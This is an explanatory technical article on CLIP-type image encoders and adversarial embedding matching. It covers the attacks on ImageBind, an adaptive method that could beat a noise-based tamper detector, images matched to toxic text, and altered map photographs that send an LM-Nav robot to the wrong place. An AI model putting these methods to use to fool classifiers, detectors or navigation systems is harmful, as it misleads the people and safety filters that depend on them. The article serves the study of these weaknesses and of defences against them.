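# When CLIP and people disagree about what an image shows

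## How CLIP turns an image into a label

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an OpenAI model that places images and text in a single vector space, with matching images and text close together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it to avoid a limitation of earlier image classifiers, which could choose only among categories fixed before training. Adding a category meant collecting labelled photographs of it. CLIP instead takes its categories as text when it is used. To sort pictures into "violin" and "parachute", a user writes those two words, and the model picks whichever is nearer to each picture in the vector space.

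Labelling images this way, without training on the specific classes, is called zero-shot classification. It works well enough that many other systems now use CLIP and its successors. But the label depends entirely on where the model places the image in its embedding space, and that doesn't always match what people see. The model can place two images that people can't tell apart far from each other and label them differently, or place two images that people would never confuse in nearly the same spot.

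### Two encoders, one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. Each then multiplies its list by a learned matrix, so that both lists have the same number of coordinates, and rescales the result to length one. The resulting vector is the embedding of the image or text. Since all embeddings have the same length, they differ only in direction, and the natural measure of their closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

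Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP. Five use a ResNet, an older convolutional design, as the image encoder, and three use a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 give the network's size (base or large) and the width of each patch in pixels. The best version was a ViT-L/14 that takes images 336 pixels on a side. Experiments on "CLIP" may use any of the eight, or a later copy by someone else, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

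The team trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query to limit how much common subjects outnumbered rare ones. The texts are words that happened to accompany the images and were not written as labels.

Training is a matching task. The model receives a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768), computes the similarity of every image to every text, which makes just over a billion similarities, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and all the others low. Written out, the training procedure minimises

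$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\, v_j\cdot t_i}}\right]$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of the i-th image, $t_i$ the embedding of its text, and the dot product of the two is their cosine similarity. The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text i. The factor γ is the logit scale, a learned number that multiplies every similarity before the exponential. It looks like a technicality, and it turns out to matter a good deal for how confident CLIP's labels appear.

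The team first tried a network that predicts the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicts which words occur and ignores their order. Replacing word prediction with matching made that baseline another four times as efficient, so the team chose matching. The matching formula rewards only what separates the right text from the other 32,767 in the batch. It doesn't compare pictures with one another or refer to human vision, so it doesn't require photographs that look alike to get similar embeddings, though they usually will because similar texts tend to accompany them.

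### From similarity to probability

Classification reuses half of the training task, with class descriptions in place of captions. The user supplies a list of classes. Each name goes into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns the resulting sentence into an embedding. The image encoder embeds the picture. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each class, multiplies it by the logit scale, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

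$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\gamma\, v\cdot t_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\, v\cdot t_j}}$$

Here x is the picture, v its embedding and $t_k$ the embedding of class k. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

The template affects CLIP's accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Web captions are also rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues found that the plain template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over bare names, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates for each class added another 3.5 points. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero still used averaged templates five years later in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026).

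With all this in place, the best CLIP model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, as many as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on 1.28 million labelled examples from that dataset. The correct class was among CLIP's five most probable for 95% of the photographs, so for nearly one in five, CLIP ranked it second to fifth.

How close is close? Take a logit scale of 100, the most that the training procedure allowed, and a picture whose similarity is 0.28 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog". Multiplied by 100 these become 28 and 24, and the softmax depends only on the difference:

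$$p(\text{cat}) = \frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{24}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.98$$

If the image embedding shifts slightly, so that its similarities to "cat" and "dog" become 0.25 and 0.27, the scaled difference is −2 and the probability of "cat" falls to $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12%. Each similarity has changed by only 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the prediction has gone from a near-certain "cat" to a fairly confident "dog". If the two class descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other (an assumed figure), the image embedding needs to turn by only about five and a half degrees to produce this change.

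The 98% is high mostly because CLIP multiplies the similarities by 100, so it doesn't mean the image is far from getting a different label. Radford and colleagues started training with a scale of about 14, let training adjust it, and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. With the same similarities of 0.28 and 0.24, the label would still be "cat" at a smaller scale, but its probability would be 64% at a scale of 14 and 51% with no scaling.

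The probability CLIP gives a class also depends on the other classes in the list. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) expresses CLIP's prediction as a function of the image and the vocabulary of class names (its formula leaves out the logit scale, which affects the probabilities but not which class wins). Adding "fox" to the list above, with a similarity of 0.30, lowers the probability of "cat" from 98% to 12% for the same image. The length of the list also matters, since a class with a similarity of 0.28 gets 99.97% against one rival at 0.20 but 75% against 999 such rivals.

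The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, not on how high they are. Similarities of 0.08 and 0.04 give "cat" the same 98% as 0.28 and 0.24, even if the picture shows a lighthouse. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers and object detectors of this sort on objects missing from the class list, and found that the models frequently labeled them as something on the list. When the researchers added more classes to try to fix this, performance got worse on both the known classes and the unknown objects.

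### Two kinds of disagreement

CLIP and people disagree about images in two ways. In the first, the image's embedding vector changes direction although people see no change in the image. This can happen when someone alters the pixels slightly or when ordinary file processing does. In the most extreme case, such changes can make CLIP give one photograph any of ten labels while it looks the same to people.

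In the other kind of disagreement, CLIP gives almost the same embedding to two images that look very different to people. For example, an object may face the other way, or the number of objects on a table may differ. Researchers call such images CLIP-blind pairs. No choice of class descriptions can reliably separate them, because each description will be about equally similar to both images.

An image's embedding can move a long way without changing the label, as long as the same class stays nearest, but a tiny movement can change the label when two classes are almost equally near. Sometimes a label misses a visible detail and the cause is hard to locate. In November 2026 the French company Mistral published *Clipstral* (2026), a paper on a new CLIP-type encoder, along with a test of small details in large photographs. The test uses 191 images, averaging 2246 by 1583 pixels. Each has one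 correct caption and up to three false ones that differ from it in a single detail, such as whether the statues on a distant bridge are golden or white. People chose the correct caption 98.6% of the time, while every model in the comparison scored within ten points of chance on the full images. The models also scored near chance when a grey square replaced the picture, which suggests that the captions alone did not reveal the answer. Because each item compares several captions with one image, a wrong choice could mean that the image embedding lost the colour of the statues, or that it kept the colour and the text embeddings failed to pick it out.

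### Putting a number on visible change

Claims that a change to an image is invisible are hard to compare unless the size of the change is measured. Three measures are in common use, and none involves a person looking at the image.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers give ε in 255ths of the full range. A budget of 4/255 lets every value in the picture rise or fall by up to 4.

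The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, works from an average. One takes the difference between the two images at every pixel value, squares it, and averages the squares to get the mean squared error, MSE. Then

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels, with higher figures for more similar images. If every value changes by exactly four steps the PSNR is about 36 decibels, and if every value changes by one step it is about 48.

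The structural similarity index, SSIM, tries to come nearer to perception by comparing small windows of the two images. For windows a and b it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The average over all windows is the score for the image. Identical images score 1, and a loss of contrast or a scrambling of local pattern lowers the figure.

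Each of these measures can mislead. If a photograph of a picket fence is shifted one pixel sideways, hardly anyone will notice, but the values along every slat jump across much of the range, so ε is enormous and both PSNR and SSIM fall. PSNR can also miss a visible change. In a photograph of the size used in Mistral's test, brightening a square of 20 by 20 pixels in a clear sky by 100 steps leaves a visible blemish, which ε detects. But PSNR averages the error over three and a half million pixels, so it is still nearly 48 decibels. That is far better than the 36 decibels for a faint change of four steps everywhere, which most people would miss. A small ε or a high PSNR is decent evidence that people will see no difference, but only human observers can settle it.

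### CLIP-type encoders in 2026

CLIP is an old model by now. In the model card for one released version, *clip vit base patch32*, OpenAI described it as a research output for research communities. Its design is used much more widely than that. Char and colleagues list image generation, language models that take images, video understanding and image segmentation among the applications, and note that these systems inherit CLIP encoders or use their embeddings. *Clipstral* adds searching media collections and removing near-duplicate pictures. Removing near-duplicates relies directly on the assumption that images with similar embeddings look alike.

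The most prominent successor to CLIP is SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind. CLIP was trained to match images and texts by comparing them across a batch, whereas the original SigLIP was trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or not. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept that method and added training on captions and image regions, partly to help the encoder locate things in an image. Their largest model reaches 85.0% on ImageNet without training on its classes, compared with 75.5% for CLIP's ViT-L/14, which was tested on smaller images. Zero-shot labelling still means choosing the class description with the highest score, so the label can still change when two scores are close.

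Many people now use these encoders through multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Chen, Ni and colleagues report in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) that most such models build on a pretrained visual encoder. For Qwen3-VL, for example, Alibaba started from the published SigLIP 2 weights and trained them further, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Yang, Tang and colleagues tested all 210 pairings of 70 encoders with three small language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Encoders trained on images paired with text ranked highest, especially the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families. The only original CLIP encoder tested ranked 25th at best.

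Some developers have begun to do without a separate image encoder. Four of the five sizes of Google's Gemma 4 have one, but *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that feeds patches of the image almost directly into the language model. Chen and colleagues predict that such designs will catch up with those that use encoders at a training budget about a thousandth of what recent flagship models use, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they trained. They expect it to take much longer for describing photographs and reading text in images. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured the encoder's advantage in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* When a small language model had to read digits off documents, access to the image raised its accuracy from 62% to 90% with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, but by only two or three points without an encoder.

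CLIP compares class names with a single pooled embedding of the image, but a multimodal language model usually works from many vectors per image. Qwen3-VL, for instance, passes its language model one visual token for every two-by-two block of features, so the language model may have access to details that the pooled embedding has lost. CLIP's labeling failures are therefore a reason to test systems built on such encoders, but they don't prove that those systems fail in the same way.

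## One photograph given any of ten labels

Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, changed the pixels of 13,394 ordinary photographs, typically by about one brightness level out of 255, until a CLIP-type model gave each photograph a wrong label they had chosen. The changes reduced the model's accuracy on these photographs from 99.38% to zero. Depending on the changes, the model could label the same photograph of a parachute as a fish, a church or a chain saw.

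### The model and the photographs

The experiment ran on Meta's ImageBind rather than OpenAI's own CLIP. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model as one embedding space for six types of input, including images, text and audio. The model's image and text encoders come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains models by CLIP's method. The image encoder is a ViT-H with 630 million parameters, one size larger than the ViT-L in OpenAI's best CLIP. For images and text, ImageBind is therefore a CLIP-type model, and it labels pictures in the same way. Salman and colleagues add one worked example on CLIPSeg, a CLIP-based model that marks the part of an image matching a text prompt.

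The photographs come from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes: tench (a freshwater fish), English springers (a dog breed), churches, parachutes, golf balls, French horns, chain saws, cassette players, gas pumps and garbage trucks. Few of these look alike, so the test is easy. ImageBind misclassified 83 of the 13,394 photographs.

### Embedding matching

Most attacks on image classifiers adjust an image's pixels until the classifier's output changes. Salman and colleagues instead adjusted the pixels until the image's embedding matched that of a second image, the target, without using labels. Salman, Shams and Liu had introduced this procedure, called embedding matching, a month earlier in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024).

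Write f for the image encoder, $x_0$ for the original photograph, Δx for the change to its pixels and $x_{tg}$ for the target picture. The procedure minimises

$$L(x_0+\Delta x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x_0+\Delta x) - f(x_{tg})\rVert^2$$

which is half the squared distance between the two embeddings. In Hugging Face's *imagebind model*, a public copy of the ImageBind code, the last step for an image rescales its vector to length one. For two unit vectors u and v, half the squared distance is

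$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+1-2\,u\cdot v) = 1-u\cdot v$$

so minimising this loss is the same as maximising cosine similarity.

To lower the loss, the procedure needs to know which way to move each pixel. The gradient gives the answer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx J^{\top}\big(f(x_0+\Delta x)-f(x_{tg})\big)$$

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each embedding coordinate changes in response to a small change in each pixel value. ImageBind takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, and returns 1,024 coordinates, so J has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. At each step, the encoder embeds the current image and the procedure subtracts the target embedding from the result. Multiplying this difference by the transposed Jacobian gives a direction for every pixel value, and the procedure moves the pixels a small step the opposite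 way. The equation is approximate because it uses the Jacobian of the original photograph throughout, whereas in practice a deep-learning library recomputes the gradient at every step.

The embedding reaches the target long before the picture has changed much, so the parachute doesn't turn into a visible fish. In principle it could, because the loss doesn't penalize changing pixels and the procedure sets no perturbation budget.

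Salman and colleagues wanted a typical embedding as the target for each class. They averaged the embeddings of all the photographs in the class and used the photograph embedding closest to that average. This ensures that some image has the target embedding. No image could match the average exactly, because the average of different unit vectors always has a length less than one.

Any step size, or learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.09 worked, and the smallest needed about 25,000 steps while the largest needed about 3,000. In a typical run, the cosine similarity between the altered photograph and its target reached 0.98.

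### From 99.38% to 0%

Salman and colleagues altered every photograph nine times, once to match each of the other classes, which produced 120,546 images. ImageBind classified none of them as what they visibly show. In the example the paper covers in most detail, nine altered copies of one parachute photograph receive nine different labels, and the original receives the tenth.

Salman and colleagues repeated the procedure on subsets of three harder collections, and accuracy after matching was again 0%, so the easy classes don't explain the result. Before matching, ImageBind's accuracy was 75.37% on Imagewang (which mixes the Imagenette classes with ten dog breeds), 62.9% on ten classes from MS-COCO and 68.88% on ten from Google's Open Images.

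A single photograph can be given many more than ten labels. A follow-up paper, *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024), replaced the target picture with text and matched photographs directly to the text's embedding. The texts were 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the procedure succeeded with all of them. One photograph of a strawberry was matched to each of the 68 one-token comments in turn. Text targets took more work than picture targets, about 8,000 steps at the highest learning rate.

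### How large the change is

Salman and colleagues measured image quality on 1,000 randomly chosen examples from each of three sources. The mean PSNR was 47 dB for ImageNet photographs, 46 dB for MS-COCO and 49 dB for Open Images, and the mean SSIM lay between 0.980 and 0.985. Turning the PSNR formula round gives the typical change in a pixel value (strictly, the root of the mean squared change):

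$$\sqrt{\text{MSE}} = \frac{255}{10^{47/20}} \approx 1.14$$

That is a little over one level out of 255. It is about 1.3 levels at 46 dB and 0.9 at 49 dB. People are unlikely to notice a change this small spread over a whole photograph, but the only evidence is these scores and the printed examples, since there was no test on observers.

The paper also states that the average absolute pixel difference stays below 0.03, but it never states which scale it uses. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.03 is 7.7 levels. But models of this type usually take rescaled values. The preprocessing code in the Hugging Face copy of ImageBind subtracts a mean from each colour and divides by about 0.27, and on that scale 0.03 is only about two levels. The PSNR figures are consistent with either scale. An average absolute difference can never exceed the root mean square difference, so for a typical ImageNet photograph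 it is at most 1.14 levels, which is 0.0045 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.017 on the rescaled one. A limit of 0.03 would therefore be very loose on the 0-to-1 scale but fairly close on the rescaled one.

An average also hides the largest changes. For the text-matched images in *Unaligning Everything*, Salman and colleagues count about 4,500 pixels that changed by more than 0.03, 25 by more than 0.1 and one by more than 0.2. With one-token comments as targets, the largest change in an image averaged 0.09, which is 23 levels if the values are on the 0-to-1 scale and about 6 if they are on the rescaled one. Measured by their largest change, as in a perturbation budget, these images changed several times more than their PSNR suggests.

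### Where the near-certain probabilities come from

ImageBind assigns the false label a probability above 0.999 in every row of the printed Imagenette results, and it assigns some of the other classes almost none. When an image of a cassette player is given the embedding of a tench, for instance, the probability of "garbage truck" is about $4\times10^{-19}$.

The formula in the paper cannot produce such numbers if both embeddings have length one. It applies the softmax to the plain dot products of image and text embeddings, without a logit scale. Dot products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, so the probabilities of two classes could differ at most by a factor of

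$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{-1}} = e^2 \approx 7.4$$

If CLIP applied a softmax directly to the cosine similarities, the top label out of ten could never get more than 45%. The printed probabilities for "tench" and "garbage truck" differ by a factor of more than $10^{18}$, which has a natural logarithm of about 42. Since two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, CLIP must multiply them by at least 21 before the softmax.

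The missing factor is a learned logit scale. The code in the Hugging Face copy rescales the text embedding to length one and then multiplies it by this scale, so the paper's symbol for the text embedding already includes it. If the scale is 100, CLIP's upper limit, a difference of 0.42 in cosine similarity is enough to explain the $4\times10^{-19}$.

Salman and colleagues take the values close to 0 and 1 as a sign that the classifications are stable, but with a large logit scale, such values don't show that. Other examples in the paper are less clear-cut. On CLIPSeg, all nine matches won, but one got only 51%, with 46% going to the picture's true class. One match on Open Images won with 67%.

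### What random noise does

The altered images would be mere curiosities if the images nearly identical to them were all labelled correctly. To check this, Salman and colleagues added Gaussian noise (a separate random amount for every pixel value) to the altered images and classified the results.

With noise of standard deviation 0.02, all the matched images tested kept the false label with high confidence. At 0.03, most of the matched parachute images regained the correct label. So the false label holds only in a small region around each matched image.

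Saving an image in an ordinary lossless file rounds every value to a whole level, which introduces a typical error of about 0.3 levels. Noise of 0.02 is larger, at 5 levels on the 0-to-1 scale or 1.4 on the rescaled one. A matched image that keeps its false label under that much noise should also keep it when saved.

Salman and colleagues took one unaltered photograph from each class, made 100 noisy copies of it, and found mistakes only when the noise was well above the level that undoes a match. The exact threshold is uncertain. According to the paper's text, every noisy copy was labelled correctly at noise levels of 0.3 or below, but one of its figures includes a picture with noise of 0.3 that ImageBind labelled a church, next to two that it labelled correctly. The figure may use photographs from outside the main test. Ten photographs are also a small sample, since 100 noisy copies of one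 picture reveal little about how other pictures would fare.

Even so, the gap is wide. Originals mostly keep their label at ten times the noise that makes matched images lose theirs.

### A detector built on the gap

Salman and colleagues used this difference to detect tampering. Their detector classifies an image, adds noise, and classifies it again. It reports a modification only if the two labels differ. Its accuracy on Imagenette depends on the amount of noise. The middle columns of the table below give the noise in levels out of 255 for the two possible pixel scales.

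| Noise (standard deviation) | Levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1 | Levels, if pixels are rescaled | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 8 | 2 | 64% |
| 0.04 | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 77 | 21 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 179 | 48 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 230 | 62 | 50% |

The detector's accuracy is 50% at both ends of the range, but for different reasons. At 0.02, neither originals nor matched images change their label, so the detector flags nothing as modified. It is right only about the originals, which implies that they made up half the test. At 0.9, almost every image changes its label, and the detector flags everything as modified.

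With an even split, the 64% accuracy at 0.03 means that the detector caught only 28% of the matched images, if it passed all the originals. That fits poorly with the statement that most matched images lose the false label at this level. Perhaps the parachutes in the text lost it more easily than the other images. At 0.7, if the detector caught all the matched images, 81% accuracy means that about 38% of the originals set off a false alarm.

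Between 0.04 and 0.3 the detector made no mistakes, but the images it faced came from a procedure that had no reason to prepare for noise. Someone who knows about the detector can change the procedure. Instead of matching one image to the target, they would match a whole cloud of noisy copies, by minimising the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x_0+\Delta x+n) - f(x_{tg})\rVert^2\right]$$

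where n is fresh noise at every step. An image that does well on this loss keeps its false label when the detector adds noise of the same strength, and then the two labels agree.

Salman and colleagues do not report a test against such images. The nearest evidence comes from *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* by Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), who had attacked ImageBind's embeddings half a year earlier. They tried JPEG compression as a defence, expecting it to remove the added pattern, and the attack's success rate on ImageBind fell from 100% to 5%. When they built an approximation of JPEG into the optimisation, success against the protected model rose to 88%. They also report evading detectors that look for inconsistency between an image and altered versions of it, which is the principle of the noise test.

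So an attacker who prepares for the detector could probably defeat it, at least at the lower noise levels. The detector might still make the attack harder, because an image that has to keep its false label at a noise level of 0.3 may need a much larger change than one level per pixel, possibly one that people can see. Nobody has measured this for embedding matching.

A later defence, *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025), tries to repair the image instead of reporting it. It uses a generative model to produce several cleaned-up versions of the input, then combines the results for all of them. On ImageBind, this reduced the success rate of attacks like Zhang's to nearly zero. But an attacker may be able to optimise against the generative model too, an objection Zhang and colleagues raise to Defense-GAN, an older defence of this type.

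### What the 0% measures

Salman and colleagues report that ImageBind has a zero-shot accuracy of 99.38% but a "systematic accuracy" of 0%, and conclude that it does well on the benchmark but fails completely under systematic evaluation. The first figure is the share of ordinary photographs that the model labels correctly. The second is the share it still labels correctly after an optimiser has searched for a nearby image that the model mislabels. The optimiser always found one, so the 0% is the same result as a 100% success rate for the attack.

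The paper says that systematic evaluation would ideally draw random samples from the inputs an application could receive. Because that is impossible with so many dimensions, it uses matched images and noisy images as approximations. But a matched image is very different from a random sample, because the procedure selects it for being one the model gets wrong. A model could correctly label all but a tiny fraction of the images around a photograph and still score 0%, as long as gradient descent could find the exceptions.

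The noise tests suggest that ImageBind is such a model. Random changes much larger than the optimised ones usually leave the label of an original image unchanged. In their first paper on embedding matching, Salman and colleagues found that the embedding moved about 100 times as fast when the pixels changed along the optimised directions as when they changed along random ones. An accidental disturbance is unlikely to line up with one of the fast directions, though some everyday changes to an image are far from random.

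The 99.38% figure is also incomplete. Salman and colleagues point out that even the largest dataset covers the space of possible images very sparsely, so a benchmark can miss failures on images very close to its own photographs. Here the benchmark missed 120,546 such failures. Which figure is relevant depends on who supplies the images. Someone sorting holiday pictures can expect an error rate close to 0.6% on similar classes. For a filter that people have a motive to get past, the worst case matters, and 0% fairly describes how ImageBind performs without a defence.

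### Does a match mislead every system?

Salman and colleagues argue that their work is not an adversarial attack. They say such attacks exploit the features of one classifier, whereas embedding matching doesn't involve a classifier. Its results should therefore be the same for any system that works from the embedding.

The logic is sound for an exact match, because any calculation that starts from the embedding gives the same answer for two images that share one. But at a cosine similarity of 0.98, the angle between the embeddings is still about 11 degrees, and a system that draws fine distinctions could tell them apart. The contrast with adversarial attacks is also weaker than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues had already minimised one minus the cosine similarity on the same model, which is the same loss for unit vectors. They targeted embeddings of text and other inputs, and kept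 the pixel changes within a fixed budget.

Their results support the broader claim. They altered one set of images by up to 16 levels and misled ImageBind's zero-shot labeling every time. They then fed the altered embeddings to a separate image generator, and an independent classifier detected the chosen target in 64% of the resulting pictures. Only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs showed the right object. In another test, they gave images the embedding of "A criminal with a gun" and had a language model describe them. About two thirds of the descriptions mentioned something unsafe, while none of the descriptions of the original images did.

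But changing a generated picture takes a closer match to the target than changing a label does. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind without access to its gradients, they stopped as soon as the label changed, at a cosine similarity to the target text of about 0.26. Hardly any of the pictures generated from those embeddings showed the target. When they continued to 0.37, 38% did.

The claim is also limited to systems that share the encoder. The independent classifier, a separately trained Vision Transformer, labelled the original object correctly in 77% of the altered photographs, down from 85% before the alteration, and never gave them the target label. Images made for ImageBind always fooled OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer, because ImageBind uses that model's image encoder, but they never fooled OpenCLIP's ResNet version, even though it also belongs to the CLIP family.

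Embedding matching may also fail on multimodal language models that read many vectors per image, even when they use the same encoder, because the method controls only the one vector that ImageBind uses to compute its embedding.

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses can also optimise one image against several encoders at once. Zhang and colleagues did this with OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer and ResNet, and the images misled both every time. They also misled ImageBind in 100% of cases and an early version of AudioCLIP, a ResNet-based model for sound and images, in 90%, although the optimisation had used neither.

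## Unrelated pictures given the same label, and the geometry behind it

Salman and colleagues also used their procedure to give pictures that look nothing alike the same embedding. They altered randomly chosen MS-COCO photographs of a vase, a train, a clock, an airplane and a cake until ImageBind labelled all five "zebra". To a person, each still looks like the original object. They also altered pictures from the web of a stop sign, a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel so that the model recognised each as a "speed limit 70" sign.

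Their first paper on embedding matching has more such examples. A church, some golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry all received nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a boy with a tench. Salman and colleagues also started from a picture of random noise and matched it to a photograph. They show similar examples for three of OpenAI's CLIP models and for five vision transformers outside the CLIP family.

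A procedure that can give any photograph the embedding of any target can give five photographs the embedding of one target. If two altered pictures each have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the zebra, each is about 11.5 degrees from it, so they are at most 23 degrees apart, and their similarity to each other is at least 0.92. The five altered photographs are therefore not evidence of a weakness beyond the one already shown, but they do raise the question of what an embedding leaves out and whether people would care about it.

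### Photographs matched to any text

The target can also be a text. The procedure succeeded with all 992 toxic comments that Salman and colleagues tried on ImageNet photographs. They counted a match as a success if ImageBind, classifying the altered image, chose the intended comment, which only requires the image to be nearer to that comment than to the others on the list. Each altered image was also more similar to its comment than the comments were to one another, so ImageBind was unlikely to choose a different one.

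The published sizes of the changes are hard to reconcile. For these comments the mean PSNR is 43 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 1.8 levels out of 255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is then about 2.7. But the paper gives mean lengths of 0.98 for one-token comments, 0.83 for two tokens and 0.47 for three. Rescaled pixel values would make the gap larger. The change is faint even by the PSNR figure, but how faint is uncertain.

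### A robot sent to the wrong place

A false match can also misdirect a robot. In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) used altered images to change the route of a robot running LM-Nav, a system that follows directions in everyday language, such as "go past the fire hydrant to the stop sign". A language model first extracts the landmarks from the directions. CLIP's ViT-L/14 then compares each landmark with photographs stored in a map, where every location has a front and a rear view from an earlier drive. A search algorithm picks a route that scores well on the landmarks without being too long, and a separate model drives the robot along it.

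Islam and colleagues altered some of the stored photographs so that CLIP would find the landmarks along a route of their choice, ending at a location of their choice. They left the language model, CLIP and the search algorithm alone. The typical change was about two levels per pixel value (a mean PSNR of 43 dB for images matched to other images and 40 dB for images matched to text). They tested ten routes in each of two outdoor environments, with these results:

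| Measure | Larger map (278 locations) | Smaller map (241 locations) |
|---|---|---|
| Route ended somewhere other than intended | 100% | 100% |
| Altered locations accepted as the landmarks | 91.7% | 79.9% |
| Overlap with the attackers' planned route | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Route ended at the attackers' chosen location | 90% | 30% |

The attack diverted the robot on all 20 routes but brought it to the chosen place on only 12. Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to how LM-Nav adds up scores over all the landmarks. An earlier location with a very high score can outweigh the final one, and the robot then goes back to the earlier location.

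The experiments used recorded maps on a laboratory workstation, so the system planned these routes but did not drive them in traffic. The attack also requires access to the stored map. Islam and colleagues suggest that specially designed objects in the street might have the same effect, but they did not test any. Their result does show that CLIP's errors can affect a system even when nobody looks at a label. Someone inspecting the altered map would see ordinary photographs of the right places.

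### Fast directions and unchanging ones

Why does such a small change move the embedding so far? ImageBind's input has 150,528 pixel values, so a small change to a picture is a step in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The Jacobian J predicts the resulting movement of the embedding:

$$f(x_0+\Delta x)\approx f(x_0)+J\,\Delta x$$

The embedding stays where it is, according to this formula, whenever $J\,\Delta x=0$. That is a system of 1,024 equations, one per embedding coordinate, in 150,528 unknowns. Each equation rules out at most one independent direction, which leaves at least

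$$150{,}528-1{,}024=149{,}504$$

independent directions in which the pixels can change while the embedding does not. Together they form the null space of the Jacobian. All of this holds only "to first order", meaning for steps so small that the curvature of f has no noticeable effect.

At most 1,024 directions remain, and the embedding moves much faster along some of them than along others. A singular value decomposition sorts them by speed. It writes the Jacobian as

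$$J=\sum_{i} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where $v_i$ is a pattern of pixel changes, $u_i$ is the direction in which the embedding moves when that pattern is added, and the singular value $s_i$ is the speed of the movement. Salman and colleagues computed this for ImageBind and found that a few patterns dominate. They also stepped along the patterns and measured how far the embedding really moved. The measured speeds agreed well with the singular values, so the linear formula works close to an ordinary photograph.

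The matching procedure finds directions in which the embedding changes about 100 times as fast as in random directions and about 10,000 times as fast as in null-space directions.

The factor of 100 reveals how few directions do most of the work. A random step spreads its length evenly over all 150,528 dimensions, so its typical speed is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{150{,}528}}$$

If all 1,024 patterns were equally fast, the fastest would be only $\sqrt{150{,}528/1{,}024}\approx 12$ times as fast as a random direction. If only one pattern had any effect, the factor would be $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$. For a factor of at least 100, the sum of the squared singular values can be at most about 15 times the largest square. The 15 is rough because "two orders of magnitude" is rough, but the sensitivity is clearly concentrated in far fewer than 1,024 directions. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough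 for Vision Representations* (2026) supports this for CLIP itself. Its estimates of the leading singular values fall off rapidly, as they do for DINOv2 and MAE, two encoders trained on images alone.

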